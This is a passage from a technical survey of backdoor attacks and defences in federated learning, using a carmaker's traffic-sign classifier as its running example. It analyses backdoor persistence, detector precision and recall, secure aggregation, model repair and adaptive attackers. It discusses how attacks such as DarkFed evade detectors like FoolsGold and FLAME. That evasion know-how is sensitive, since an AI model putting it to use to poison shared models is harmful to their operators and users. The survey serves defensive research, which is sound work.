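- Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPA*, found that their attack, which uses a single malicious client, still worked after 1,000 honest rounds. Conventional backdoors typically faded after 100 to 200.
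- In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the attackers left after 400 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, and the backdoor remained stable for over 1,000 more. Neurotoxin and a fixed patch declined.
- Qin and colleagues report that DOPA remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds under the trimmed mean.

These figures probably overstate how long the backdoors last. Optimised triggers in BackFed had an ASR of up to 60% before any poisoning, so an attack using one could have a lifespan of 299 rounds at a 50% threshold even if honest training had removed the entire backdoor.

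Subtracting the attack success rate (ASR) of an unpoisoned control model gives a better measure of the backdoor's remaining effect. If the ASR is 95% when the attack stops and the control's stays at 60%, the backdoor has lost half its effect when the gap shrinks from 35 points to 17.5. The ASR is then still 77.5%, far above the usual threshold.

Papers disagree about whether forgetting is ever complete. Dai and Li expect honest training to erase any backdoor eventually, however strong the attacker. *STAIN-FL* concludes that honest training alone cannot remove one, and finds that backdoors are especially durable when attackers poison only occasionally. Few experiments run for much more than 1,000 honest rounds, so slow forgetting remains possible. But even a backdoor that fades over 5,000 rounds would persist through many releases if the operator releases a new model every few hundred rounds.

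### Backdoors learned on shadow data

No published study seems to have measured how long a backdoor lasts when fake clients plant it without task data. Li and colleagues did not set persistence as a goal for DarkFed, and their simulations included no honest rounds after the attack. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* mentions FakeBA, another attack in which fake clients plant a backdoor without real data, but does not report how long that backdoor lasts.

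Such a backdoor may fade quickly. In another experiment by Dai and Li, the backdoor lasted longer when the attacker mixed more ordinary images into each training batch. They argue that the model needs ordinary cars in that training to learn how the poisoned ones differ. A fake client has no plain stop signs for this comparison, so it can only teach the model to distinguish dogs with a yellow square from dogs without one. That distinction may be weaker on real signs.

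An attacker without data can't use most of the methods for making backdoors durable. Chameleon needs images of the original and target classes, SPA needs images of the target class, and the attack in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* needs real data to simulate honest clients. Neurotoxin is the exception, because it chooses which weights to avoid by looking at changes in the global model, which every selected client receives.

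Other features of DarkFed could make its backdoor last. Output matching keeps the model's outputs on ordinary images almost unchanged, so honest clients' training has few new errors to correct. The attack also penalises large updates, and Li and colleagues suspect that this leads it to a solution near the current global model that works for both the main task and the backdoor. If so, honest training would do little to move the model away from that solution. Honest clients' images also contain no yellow squares, so training on them never directly teaches the model to ignore the squares.

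The closest evidence on how long a data-free backdoor lasts comes from outside federated learning. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* edits one neuron in each layer of a trained classifier by hand, so that the trigger activates these neurons and ordinary images almost never do. It proves, under certain assumptions, that fine-tuning cannot remove the backdoor. When one of these neurons outputs zero for an image, it gets no gradient from that image, so training on clean images leaves its weights unchanged.

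Training by honest federated clients would also leave such a path unchanged once it was complete. However, averaging makes the path hard to complete, and a partly built one may respond to ordinary images, so honest training could correct it. The proof also does not apply to DarkFed, which spreads its backdoor over many weights through ordinary training.

A simulation could answer the question with fairly little compute. A tester would run DarkFed and, for comparison, an attack that uses real task data, with the same trigger, server learning rate and number of malicious updates. Training would then continue for at least 300 rounds without malicious updates. Both attacks may start with an ASR near 100%, so the tester should also record how far the target label's score exceeds the next highest score on triggered images. This margin can show a difference in strength even when the ASRs are the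 same, and it will start to shrink before the ASR does.

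## Detecting malicious updates

A detector tries to identify malicious updates so that the server can discard them before averaging the rest. In the traffic-sign system, it would have to find the few fake cars among the 20 in a round without seeing any car's images. Detectors differ mainly in whether they compare clients' updates with one another, compare a client's update with its earlier ones, or test how the client's model behaves.

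Three rates describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of malicious updates it flags, precision is the share of flagged updates that are malicious, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest updates it flags.

### Similarity between clients

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduces FoolsGold, a defence designed specifically against fake identities. Fake clients share one goal, while honest clients have different data, so the fake clients' updates should resemble one another more closely than honest updates do.

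A single update is too noisy for this comparison, so the server adds up all the updates it has received from each client. It then calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of totals:

$$H_i = \sum_t \Delta_{i,t}, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\|H_i\|\,\|H_j\|}$$

For deep networks, the comparison covers only the final layer. The more closely a client matches the client most similar to it, the less weight its updates get.

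Suppose two fake cars have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and an honest car has a similarity of 0.4 to both. FoolsGold first reduces the honest car's similarity score to 0.4 × 0.4/0.95, or 0.17, because each fake car has a much closer match in the other fake car. Subtracting the scores from 1 gives the honest car a provisional weight of 0.83 and each fake car 0.05. FoolsGold then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1 and pushes the others towards 0 or 1, which leaves the honest car with a weight of 1 and the fake cars with 0.

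In a test with ten honest clients, each holding images of one handwritten digit, two fake clients were enough to make an undefended model classify 96% of ones as sevens. With FoolsGold, the same attack failed even with 990 fake clients. FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, because it detects attackers by how closely their updates resemble each other, and in one such test it penalised an honest client. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with a rule such as Multi-Krum.

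Dao and colleagues obtained much worse results in BackFed, where malicious clients hold different data and may not take part in the same rounds. The table shows the ASR with plain FedAvg and with FoolsGold.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, FedAvg | CIFAR-10, FoolsGold | FEMNIST, FedAvg | FEMNIST, FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58% | 87% | 65% | 98% |
| Split trigger (DBA) | 38% | 23% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
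| Rare real inputs | 47% | 15% | 92% | 95% |
| A3FL (optimised trigger) | 97% | 100% | 60% | 97% |
| IBA (optimised trigger) | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Fixed patch, one round of enlarged updates | 99% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

FoolsGold clearly lowered the ASR in only two of the 12 cases and often raised it. It compares updates by cosine similarity, which ignores their length, so it offers no protection against enlarged updates. Fung and colleagues left those to other defences. Even without an attack, FoolsGold reduced a FEMNIST model's accuracy from 75% to 10%, which made it unusable there.

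FoolsGold detects fake clients by the similarity of their updates. DarkFed's success against it shows that a group of fake clients can evade this check, even though training on the same shadow dataset for the same target label might make their updates similar. A single fake client also evades it, because there is no other fake client's update to compare with its own.

### Clusters of updates

*FLAME* (2021) describes a defense with three steps. The server first groups updates by direction and removes those outside the main group. This filter is meant to remove only the malicious updates that could do the most damage. The server then clips the remaining updates to a limit that it adjusts during training, and finally adds random noise to the model to disrupt what is left of a backdoor.

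Noise also damages the main task, so the server relies on filtering and clipping to limit how much it must add. If a malicious update could shift a weight by 4, the server would need a lot of noise to hide the change, but it would need much less if filtering and clipping had already reduced the possible shift to 0.1.

*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) tested FLAME with 20 clients, four of them malicious. FLAME caught at least 99.8% of malicious updates but also rejected about 32% of honest ones. A filter that keeps only a bare majority would have about this false-alarm rate. If it accepts 11 of 20 updates and rejects all four malicious ones, it must also reject five of the 16 honest ones, or 31%. On CIFAR-100, the model's accuracy averaged 57% with FLAME and 70% with FedAvg.

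An update to a large network has millions of values, which makes distances between updates hard to interpret. *RFLBAT* (2022) therefore uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions along which the updates differ most, and describes each update by its position along them. It then divides the updates into groups using K-means clustering. According to *Venomancer* (2024), which also implements the method, the server uses cosine similarity to decide which groups are benign and averages only the updates in those groups.

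PCA keeps the largest differences between updates, whatever their cause. If half the cars drive in cities and half on motorways, the main direction may separate city cars from motorway cars, and PCA may discard the difference made by the backdoor.

A fake client's update might point in an unusual direction because it contains nothing learned from real road signs, and updates from several fake clients might form a visible cluster. But honest clients' updates also differ widely late in training, and checking size won't reveal a fake client that doesn't enlarge its update. The DarkFed attack succeeded against both FLAME and RFLBAT. In general, an attacker can imitate the size, direction and similarity of honest clients' updates, so an update that passes these checks may still be malicious.

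### Consistency over rounds

FLDetector compares each client's model with that client's own history. According to *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), the server predicts a client's model from earlier models and flags the client if the actual model differs greatly from the prediction over several rounds. One unusual update is therefore not enough to exclude an honest client, such as a car that has just driven through its first snowstorm.

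This requires clients that return often. In the Japanese Gboard training, contributing phones took part in slightly more than two rounds on average, which is too few to establish a pattern. The method is much better suited to a hospital that trains in every round.

Even with enough history, differences between clients' data make prediction difficult. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients accurately and attributed the failures to non-IID data.

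A fake client might be detectable if it changes its behaviour when the attack begins. But if it has trained on the same shadow dataset since it joined, it may go undetected, because its updates may be as predictable as an honest client's.

### Behaviour of the client's model

The server can also add a client's update to the global model to reconstruct the client's model, and then test it. DeepSight does this without real data, by feeding the model random inputs and examining the output layer's activations. The implementation in *Venomancer* uses 20,000 random inputs for each of three random seeds. DeepSight then clusters the models by their behaviour and excludes those that appear to contain a well-trained backdoor.

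A fake client's training might be visible here because all its triggered images have the same label, which could shift the model's outputs towards that label. But DarkFed's output matching keeps the scores on images without the trigger almost unchanged, so the model may still respond normally to random inputs. Li and colleagues did not test DarkFed against DeepSight.

In BackdoorIndicator, the server trains the global model on a small extra task before sending it out. The task uses unrelated data, such as pictures of fruit labelled "speed limit". When clients return their models, the server measures each model's accuracy on this task separately for each class. If the accuracy for any class exceeds a threshold, the server rejects the client and assumes that this class is the attacker's target. *Coward* (2025) explains that the test works because a later backdoor tends to preserve an earlier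 one with the same target label. Ordinary training is more likely to erase the extra task.

The weakness is the unrelated data. A neural network has to give some answer for a picture of fruit, and it often picks an arbitrary class with high confidence. An honest car's model may therefore pass the threshold by accident. *Coward* argues that planting the extra task makes this bias worse.

This test might make a data-free attacker unusually easy to catch. Output matching on unrelated images trains the fake client's model to reproduce the received model's answers, including those for the planted task. An honest car trains on road signs, which does not specifically preserve that task. However, the trace may be weak if the shadow images have little in common with the server's pictures. No one seems to have tested this, although it would be a simple addition to a DarkFed simulation.

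### Detection rates in BackFed

Dao and colleagues tested six detectors on CIFAR-10 against five attacks, all carried out by clients with real task data. They calculated precision and recall only for rounds that included at least one malicious client. The table gives the range of precision and recall across the five attacks, and the ASR for two of them.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | ASR, fixed patch | ASR, A3FL |
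|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | – | – | 58% | 97% |
| FLAME | 3–12% | 7–36% | 84% | 99.6% |
| DeepSight | 1–11% | 1–17% | 68% | 97% |
| RFLBAT | 22–26% | 35–38% | 39% | 94% |
| FLDetector | 40% | 20% | 52% | 94% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 11–14% | 67–100% | 82% | 17% |
| Multi-Krum | 82–85% | 82–85% | 12% | 61% |

Multi-Krum has by far the best balance, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in every round, which a real server would not have. It rejected exactly that number, so its precision and recall are always equal and it cannot raise a false alarm in a round without attackers.

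The other rates are easier to judge when compared with chance. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 each round, rounds with at least one malicious client have 1.5 on average. A detector that flagged updates at random in those rounds would have a precision of about 15%. FLAME, DeepSight and BackdoorIndicator all had lower precision.

BackdoorIndicator's high recall is therefore less impressive than it looks, because a server that rejected every update would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 15%. Against the fixed patch, its precision of 11% and recall of 67% imply that it rejected about nine of the ten updates in a typical round with attackers. Most of the few updates it accepted must have been malicious, which would explain why the ASR was higher than with no detector. In attack-free rounds on FEMNIST, it flagged 99% of honest updates, and the model's accuracy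 was only 61%.

FLAME's high ASR probably has a similar cause. It rejected about four updates per round, nearly all of them honest, so the malicious ones had more influence on the average. FLAME may have succeeded in the tests by Abacha and colleagues partly because the malicious updates stood out more. In those tests, malicious clients made up a fifth of every round and trained for five passes through their data, while honest clients trained for two.

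FLDetector had the same precision and recall against all five attacks, which suggests that its decisions hardly depended on what the attackers did. On FEMNIST, its precision was about 10.5%, almost exactly what random flagging would achieve.

Other detectors also performed very differently on FEMNIST. DeepSight detected 94% of malicious updates carrying the fixed patch, with a precision of 58%. Multi-Krum's recall and precision both fell to 26%, even though it was still given the number of attackers. An operator therefore cannot choose a detector from results on one benchmark dataset.

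Dao and colleagues report that Multi-Krum caught 82% of the malicious updates in the IBA attack, about the same share as in the other attacks, and that BackdoorIndicator caught 99%. These figures do not support their claim that optimised triggers reduce detection to near-random levels. The ASR was still 100% with both defences, probably in part because optimised triggers also fool honestly trained models.

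### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector has low precision when attackers are rare. Suppose 1% of updates are malicious, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 10,000 updates, it flags 90 of the 100 malicious ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged updates, about 15%, are malicious.

In general, if a share $p$ of updates is malicious, $r$ is the recall and $q$ is the false-alarm rate, then

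$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + q(1-p)}$$

The same detector gives very different results as $p$ changes:

| Malicious share of updates | Share of flagged updates that are malicious |
|---|---|
| 20% | 82% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% |

Most tests of detectors use a malicious share of 10% or 20%, but Shejwalkar and colleagues propose 0.1% and 0.01% as practical limits for compromised clients. When 1% of updates are malicious, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% instead of 5% to reach 50% precision.

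Low precision matters less if the server only discards the flagged update for that round, since losing a random 5% of honest updates would hardly slow training. But detectors, like robust aggregation rules, tend to reject updates from honest clients with unusual data, so the losses are not random.

Banning flagged clients is riskier. Waiting for a second alarm helps if false alarms are independent from round to round. In the example, 81% of the malicious clients but only 0.25% of the honest ones would be flagged in both of two rounds, so about 77% of the clients flagged twice would be malicious. But an honest car with unusual data is likely to trigger the alarm every time.

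The operator should measure the false-alarm rate in long runs without attackers and check which honest clients the detector flags. Repeated alarms justify investigating an account, for example by checking its device attestation, but they do not prove an attack.

### Detectors from 2026

Newer detectors try to produce a clearer signal than whole updates do. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes SURA, which tests how easily each client's model forgets its main task. The server trains each model for 12 steps to become worse at classifying ten clean, labelled images, then measures how much the error rises. The error tends to rise more in backdoored models, so SURA rejects clients whose increase is far above the median.

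Many image networks use batch normalisation, which stores running statistics about the inputs, and the 12 steps change these statistics differently for each client. SURA resets them to the global model's values before measuring the error. In a comparison with matched false-alarm rates, the reset lowered the average ASR from 29% to 0.8%.

Kim and colleagues simulated 20 clients on CIFAR-100, four of them malicious, with every client taking part in every round. With their method, the ASR averaged 0.5% over six attacks, compared with 99% for FedAvg, and accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Three other sets of ten images worked about as well. When they applied the method to CIFAR-10 and a different network without adjusting its settings, the average ASR rose to 26%. The carmaker would need to recalibrate the threshold for its own classifier and keep the ten images secret.

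In FedSurrogate, by Abacha and colleagues, the server calculates the average cosine distance between clients' updates for each layer, then clusters the clients using only the five layers with the largest distances. A second check accumulates a score for each client over many rounds and uses it to move some clients out of the trusted group and return others to it.

FedSurrogate modifies the updates it considers malicious instead of discarding them. It replaces the five layers with those of the most similar trusted client and includes the modified update in the average at 30% of the normal weight. This is meant to preserve useful information from honest clients flagged by mistake. In a CIFAR-10 test, the method worked with up to 35% malicious clients, but the ASR reached 15% with 40% malicious clients and 75% with 45%.

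The description of the second check is inconsistent. Abacha and colleagues write that honest clients have high scores, but their procedure removes trusted clients with unusually high scores and readmits suspected clients with low ones.

*FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the detector's sensitivity in each round. The server scales all updates to a common size and raises each value to a power, which makes large values stand out from small ones. It uses a higher power when the updates point in similar directions, because a well-hidden attack may then need more magnification. The server then finds a core group of clients whose updates are most similar to everyone else's, averages that group's updates, and keeps a fixed number of updates closest to the average.

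Because the number is fixed, FAROS rejects as many updates in a round without attackers as in a round with several. Hu and colleagues do not report precision or recall. Their attack success rates also call for caution, because their text and tables give four different figures for one attack on CIFAR-10, from 2.7% to 5.4%.

| | SURA | FedSurrogate | FAROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients in the main test | 20, all in every round | 20, all in every round | 200, of which 20 per round |
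| Recall | 95.2% | 98.8–100% | Not reported |
| False-alarm rate | 1.65% | 1.1–9.1% | Not reported |
| ASR | 0.5% on CIFAR-100, 26% on CIFAR-10 | At most 2.1% | 0.5–3.8% in the main results |

SURA's rates correspond to a precision of 94% in its own test, where a fifth of the clients were malicious. If only 1% were malicious, precision would fall to 37% at the same rates. This is much better than the 15% in the earlier example, but most flagged clients would still be honest.

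The attackers in all three studies held real task data. A fake client learns nothing new about the main task, so its model may respond differently to SURA's test. Its update may also differ from honest ones in other layers than a compromised client's would. These differences could make detection easier or harder. The three methods have not been tested against an attack like DarkFed, so their success rates may not apply to data-free attackers.

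### Secure aggregation hides the signals

All these detectors need to see individual updates. Secure aggregation prevents this by design, since an update can reveal information about a client's data.

In a simplified version, two cars need to send changes of +0.03 and −0.02 to a weight. They agree on a secret random number, 5.00. The first car adds it and sends 5.03, and the second subtracts it and sends −5.02. The server can't work out either car's change from the number it receives, but the two numbers add up to the correct total of +0.01. With many cars, each pair shares a secret number, and all of these numbers cancel out in the sum.

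With secure aggregation, the server cannot compare two clients, follow one client over time or reconstruct a client's model. Fung and colleagues therefore assume that the system does not use it, and Dao and colleagues assume that the server has full access to unencrypted updates.

One partial remedy is to reveal only the summed updates of small groups of clients. *FL-PBM* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SAFELearning, which assigns clients to random groups and discloses only part of the parameters, but requires extra computation. The server can then look for suspicious groups without seeing any single client's update.

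Grouping works best when attackers are rare. Suppose the server divides 20 cars into five groups of four. If one car is fake, four groups are clean, and rejecting the fifth discards three honest updates. With four fake cars, about three of the five groups contain at least one fake on average, so the clean groups are a minority. A malicious update is also only one of four in its group's sum, which makes it harder to detect. Larger groups protect privacy better but make both problems worse.

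An operator could also run the detector inside a trusted execution environment, where it could examine individual updates without revealing them to the operator. This would restore the signals but not make them more reliable, and clients would have to trust the hardware.

### Cleaning data on the clients

Another approach is to remove poisoned images before training. In FL-PBM, which Wehbi and colleagues propose, each client cleans its own data. It adds a harmless marker to the images in each class to create a common baseline, uses PCA to reduce each image to a few numbers, and divides the class into two groups. It treats the larger group as clean and removes the smaller one if the two are clearly separate. In the remaining images that look most like the removed ones, it then blurs suspicious areas.

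In tests on German and Belgian traffic signs, with 30% malicious clients in each round, FL-PBM reduced the ASR by up to 95% compared with FedAvg. Accuracy stayed above 90% in most experiments.

These results assume that malicious clients run the cleaning software. An attacker who controls a client can switch it off, and a fake client may never have had it. Client-side cleaning therefore protects against poisoned images that honest participants collect unknowingly, but not against clients that the attacker controls.

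Wehbi and colleagues address this by running the cleaning in a trusted execution environment on the client, so that the client's owner cannot alter the process. This helps only if the server rejects every update that lacks cryptographic proof that it came from such an environment. The environment must also run the training, because otherwise the attacker could clean one dataset and train on another. Even then, the attacker chooses the data, so nothing guarantees that the larger group of images in each class is clean.

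Protected training would be a more serious obstacle for a data-free attacker. DarkFed depends on output matching, but protected software would allow only ordinary training. If all the images were unrelated to the task, ordinary training would probably ruin the classifier's accuracy.

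## Removing a backdoor and bounding what an attacker can do

Even a good detector misses some malicious updates, so the traffic-sign classifier may contain a backdoor when training ends. The carmaker can then try to remove the backdoor by repairing the model. It can also organise training so that a limited number of malicious clients provably cannot change the classifier's answers.

### Four ways to repair a model

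The simplest repair is fine-tuning, in which the server continues training the model on a small set of clean, correctly labelled images. Honest clients' updates make the model forget a backdoor in a similar way, but during fine-tuning there are no new malicious updates to restore it. In *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026), a model fine-tuned on other clients' data retained most of what it had learned from an ordinary dataset but quickly forgot a backdoored one. This is probably because ordinary images have much in common with the remaining data, while backdoored images contradict it. The test used a plain backdoor, so the result may not apply to backdoors designed to last.

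Pruning deletes parts of the network. In fine-pruning, the operator feeds clean images through the model, removes neurons that hardly respond to them, and fine-tunes the rest. The removed neurons may include those that respond only to the trigger. However, some neurons contribute to both the backdoor and the main task, so removing them also lowers accuracy.

A third method, Neural Cleanse, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to images from other classes. In the sign classifier, a small yellow patch might be enough to produce "speed limit", while "warning" would need a much larger pattern. The server then trains the model to ignore the reconstructed trigger.

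Unlearning removes the influence of particular data or clients. According to *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026), the straightforward way is to retrain from scratch without them. A faster method, FedEraser, reconstructs the model from client updates that the server stored during training. Both methods require the operator to know which clients to remove, and FedEraser also needs individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Unlike removing a compromised client, removing a fake one discards no useful knowledge about road signs.

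### Unlearning with generated images

*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of unlearning that does not require the server to know the trigger or the attackers. During training, each client searches its own data for suspicious images and trains a small generative model to produce similar ones. The server averages these generators. When training ends, the server uses the averaged generator to produce 1,000 suspicious images and trains the classifier to rate every label as equally likely for them, while keeping its answers correct on 500 clean images.

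The experiments simulated 100 clients, with 20 drawn per round, and compared several repairs. The table shows results averaged over three types of attack, with malicious clients making up 20%, 30% and 40% of the total.

| Repair | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: ASR | German traffic signs: accuracy | German traffic signs: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 98% | 96% | 99% |
| Fine-pruning | 73% | 9% | 42% | 10% |
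| Neural Cleanse | 67% | 13% | 37% | 9% |
| SCRUB-FL | 78% | 4% | 91% | 4% |

All three repairs removed most of the backdoor, but two of them made the traffic-sign classifier almost useless. Wehbi and colleagues attribute this damage to overlap between the neurons used by the backdoor and those used by the main task. Poor tuning may also have contributed, because accuracy fell much more on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10.

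Like the client-side cleaning in FL-PBM, SCRUB-FL works only if malicious clients run the defence's software honestly, which an attacker controlling a fake client has no reason to do. If no attacker reports its triggered images, the server's generator can learn only from images that honest clients flag by mistake. There would be many, because one of the two search methods splits every class into two groups and always flags the smaller one. The server might then reduce the classifier's confidence on rare but genuine signs and leave the backdoor in place.

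### Why filtering and repair may need each other

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, offer a theory of when each kind of defence works. They describe an attack by its deviation, $\delta$, which is the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one:

$$\delta = \big\|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{average honest update}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{average malicious update}]\,\big\|$$

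The "anvil" consists of outlier detection and robust aggregation. These work best against large deviations but miss malicious updates that lie among the honest ones.

The "hammer" repairs the model by fine-tuning it on clean data, which moves it towards a model trained only on clean data. Repair works best against small malicious changes, which disappear after a few steps. Removing a large change takes many steps and may reduce the model's accuracy.

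Suppose a filter stops every attack with a deviation above $\delta_1$, and a repair removes every backdoor with a deviation below $\delta_2$. If $\delta_1 = 5$ and $\delta_2 = 3$, an attacker can succeed with a deviation of 4, which is small enough to pass the filter and large enough to survive the repair. A stronger repair with $\delta_2 = 6$ would close the gap. In general, the attacker needs

$$\delta_2 < \delta < \delta_1$$

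and has no room if $\delta_2 \ge \delta_1$. Using two defences of the same kind doesn't help much, since both leave the same end of the range open. Fenaux and colleagues give FLAME as an example, because its clustering, clipping and noise do not repair the model with clean data.

### Testing the defences against an attacker who knows them

Many defences look strong because researchers test them only against attacks that weren't designed to get around them. An adaptive attacker tailors the attack to the defence. Fenaux and colleagues consider an extreme case in which the attacker knows the server's aggregation rule and all its settings, and sees the honest clients' updates in every round before sending its own.

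Such an attacker can do as much as the defence permits. If the server limits the size of updates, the attacker sends the largest update allowed. If it filters outliers, the attacker stays just close enough to the honest updates to pass. If it relies on repairing the model, the attacker makes the backdoor too strong to remove without harming performance on the main task.

Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks against 13 defences and report that one to four malicious clients out of 20 can break each of them. They tested only seven, but expect the other six to fail because these rely on similar principles or contain a part that has already failed.

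To repair models, Fenaux and colleagues used a version of fine-tuning that starts with an unusually high learning rate. This made federated models unstable, so they limited the size of each training step. The server fine-tuned on 2,000 clean images for up to 100 passes. The table shows how many of the 20 clients had to be malicious to push the ASR on CIFAR-10 above 50%, their threshold for a broken defence. They tested up to eight malicious clients. Multi-Metrics compares updates by three measures of distance and keeps the 30% that score best. The median of means averages random groups of updates and takes the median of those averages.

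| Filter or rule | Clients needed without repair | Clients needed with repair | ASR with repair | Accuracy with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 14% | 75% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 27% | 76% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 36% | 80% |
| Norm-bounding | 1 | 4 | 68% | 84% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 85% | 79% |
| Median of means, repeated | 2 | 2 | 94% | 81% |

Repair without a filter failed against a single malicious client, with an ASR of 87%. The first three combinations also worked when clients had different data, and on MNIST. Four older attacks that do not adapt to the defence had an ASR of about 4% or less against these combinations, except that model replacement reached 22% against Krum with repair.

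The protection lowers accuracy. With eight malicious clients, an undefended model was 85% accurate, compared with 75% to 80% for the three successful combinations. Fenaux and colleagues call this loss minimal, but a carmaker might not accept a classifier that misreads five to ten more signs in every hundred.

### Do the two ranges overlap?

The theory depends on there being a filter and a repair that together cover every deviation. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that such a pair exists but have not proved it. They regard the three successful combinations as evidence for the conjecture. The three failures are also consistent with the theory, since the filter and repair in those combinations may leave a gap between the ranges of deviations they cover.

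The evidence for complete overlap is weaker than the word "undefeated" suggests. With Multi-Metrics and repair, the adaptive attacker's trigger still worked on 36% of images, compared with about 4% for the older attacks. The backdoor therefore partly survived, even though its ASR was below the 50% threshold.

An update's distance from the honest average also leaves out much of what makes a backdoor hard to remove, including which weights the update changes. For example, fine-tuning may hardly affect the rarely changed weights that Neurotoxin targets. Neurotoxin still had an ASR of only 3% to 4% against the combined defences, but it included nothing to help it pass their filters.

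This matters because the attacker was less thorough against repair than against filtering. Fenaux and colleagues used the same attacks on filters alone and on filters combined with repair. They argue that an attack that is optimal against a filter is also optimal against the combination, because in both cases the attacker wants the largest deviation the filter allows. This argument holds only if deviation is all that matters. An attacker could also simulate the fine-tuning on its own images and look for a backdoor that survives it. Someone should test this attack before the carmaker relies on the result.

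Another gap in the theory is that the formula for $\delta$ describes only one round, but small deviations can add up over hundreds of rounds. If the server repairs the model only once, at the end, the accumulated change may be large, and no filter will have had a chance to reject it.

### The server's clean data

Combined defences of this kind need clean data on the server. Wehbi and colleagues object that this conflicts with the privacy goals of federated learning.

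Fenaux and colleagues reply that the server could use public data, ask a few users to volunteer theirs, or leave the fine-tuning to one trusted client, so ordinary clients need not supply the data. The 2,000 images are 4% of the total, fewer than the average client in their simulation holds (about 2,400). A larger clean set brought almost no further benefit. They accept that a server with far more data could train its own model without federated learning.

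This is a good answer for some systems. The carmaker can use the same photographs as for FLTrust, and a network of hospitals can ask one trusted member to do the repair. It is less convincing for private messages, where public text may differ from what people type on their phones. SCRUB-FL criticises the use of server-held data but still relies on 500 clean images from the labelled test set.

It is also unclear how the requirement grows with the size of the system. If a million cars hold 100 images each, 4% of the total is four million images. The number needed probably depends more on the variety of signs and conditions than on the number of cars, but the experiments don't test this.

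The operator also has to decide when to stop fine-tuning without measuring the ASR, because that requires knowing the trigger. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the operator could keep the version with the highest accuracy on clean images, which had an ASR below 50% in all 12 combinations of filter and number of attackers.

### Data-free attackers and larger systems

An attacker who knows everything can send any update that a fake client could send, so a defence that stopped every attack by such an attacker would also stop data-free attacks. But an experiment can only test particular attacks, and the ones tested all trained on real task data. A fake client's update could differ from theirs in ways that affect whether a filter or a repair works.

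DarkFed is an obvious case to test because it defeats FLAME while keeping its updates small. If the theory is right, repair should remove such a backdoor. That seems plausible, but Fenaux and colleagues did not test it, and DarkFed's effect over many rounds could still be large. A tester could check by running the DarkFed simulation with FLAME and then fine-tuning the final model on 2,000 task images.

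The number of clients also limits how far these results apply. One compromised client in 20 is a realistic threat in a network of hospitals, but the same share of a million cars would be 50,000 cars. The finding that one client can break Krum therefore does not mean that one car in a million could.

The successful defences held with a malicious share of 40%, well above the 20% in DarkFed's main tests. But random selection can give some rounds a larger share of fake clients than the average. If 20% of a million clients were fake and the server drew 20 per round, about 1% of rounds would include nine or more fakes. That is at least 45% of the round, which is beyond the range that Fenaux and colleagues tested. Drawing 1,000 clients per round would make such extremes practically impossible, but the filter would then have to work on 1,000 updates at once.

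### Shadow learning

*Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* focuses on "backdoor leakage", in which a filter misses a few malicious updates each round and these small errors accumulate. This may not matter in a short training run, but many systems keep training as their data change. In long simulations on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with 15% of clients malicious, the ASR eventually reached 99% to 100% under every existing defence tested, including RFA, Multi-Krum, FoolsGold and FLAME.

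The proposed remedy, shadow learning, trains two models. The backbone model learns from all clients without any defence, so it is accurate but contains the backdoor. The shadow model learns only from clients that pass a filter, and the server stops its training early. Early stopping helps because a model usually learns the main task before the backdoor if few malicious clients remain. The filter is necessary because many malicious clients can reverse that order.

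In the sign classifier, the backbone would label most images alone. Whenever it predicted "speed limit", the attacker's target label, the shadow model would determine the final label. The backbone would misclassify a stop sign with a yellow square, but the shadow model should still classify it correctly. When the data change, the server trains a new shadow model from scratch.

On EMNIST, shadow learning held the ASR to 0.7% when 15% of clients were malicious and to 5% when 45% were. These figures apply when the server knows the target label. If it doesn't, it can train a shadow model for each label it suspects, but protection weakens as the number of suspected labels grows.

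The filter also needs each client to send an average of how the network represents its images with the target label. When clients had different data and instead sent one average for all their images, the ASR rose to 57% even with 15% malicious clients. Like SCRUB-FL, the design assumes that malicious clients follow the protocol, for example because trusted hardware forces them to.

### A guarantee based on noise

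The evidence for all the defences described so far is experimental, so a new attack may defeat them. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that attacks within a stated limit cannot change the model's answer. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provides one for backdoors in federated learning.

After each round, the server clips the norm of the global model's weights and adds random noise to them. When training ends, it creates 1,000 noisy copies of the model and has them vote on each image. The noise blurs the difference between a clean model and a slightly backdoored one, so if the vote is clear enough, both must give the same answer.

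The proof gives each image a certified radius, which is the largest change to the attackers' training data that cannot affect the answer. For $R$ identical attackers, and with everything else held fixed, the radius follows

$$\text{radius} \propto \frac{\sigma}{R\,p\,\gamma\,q}$$

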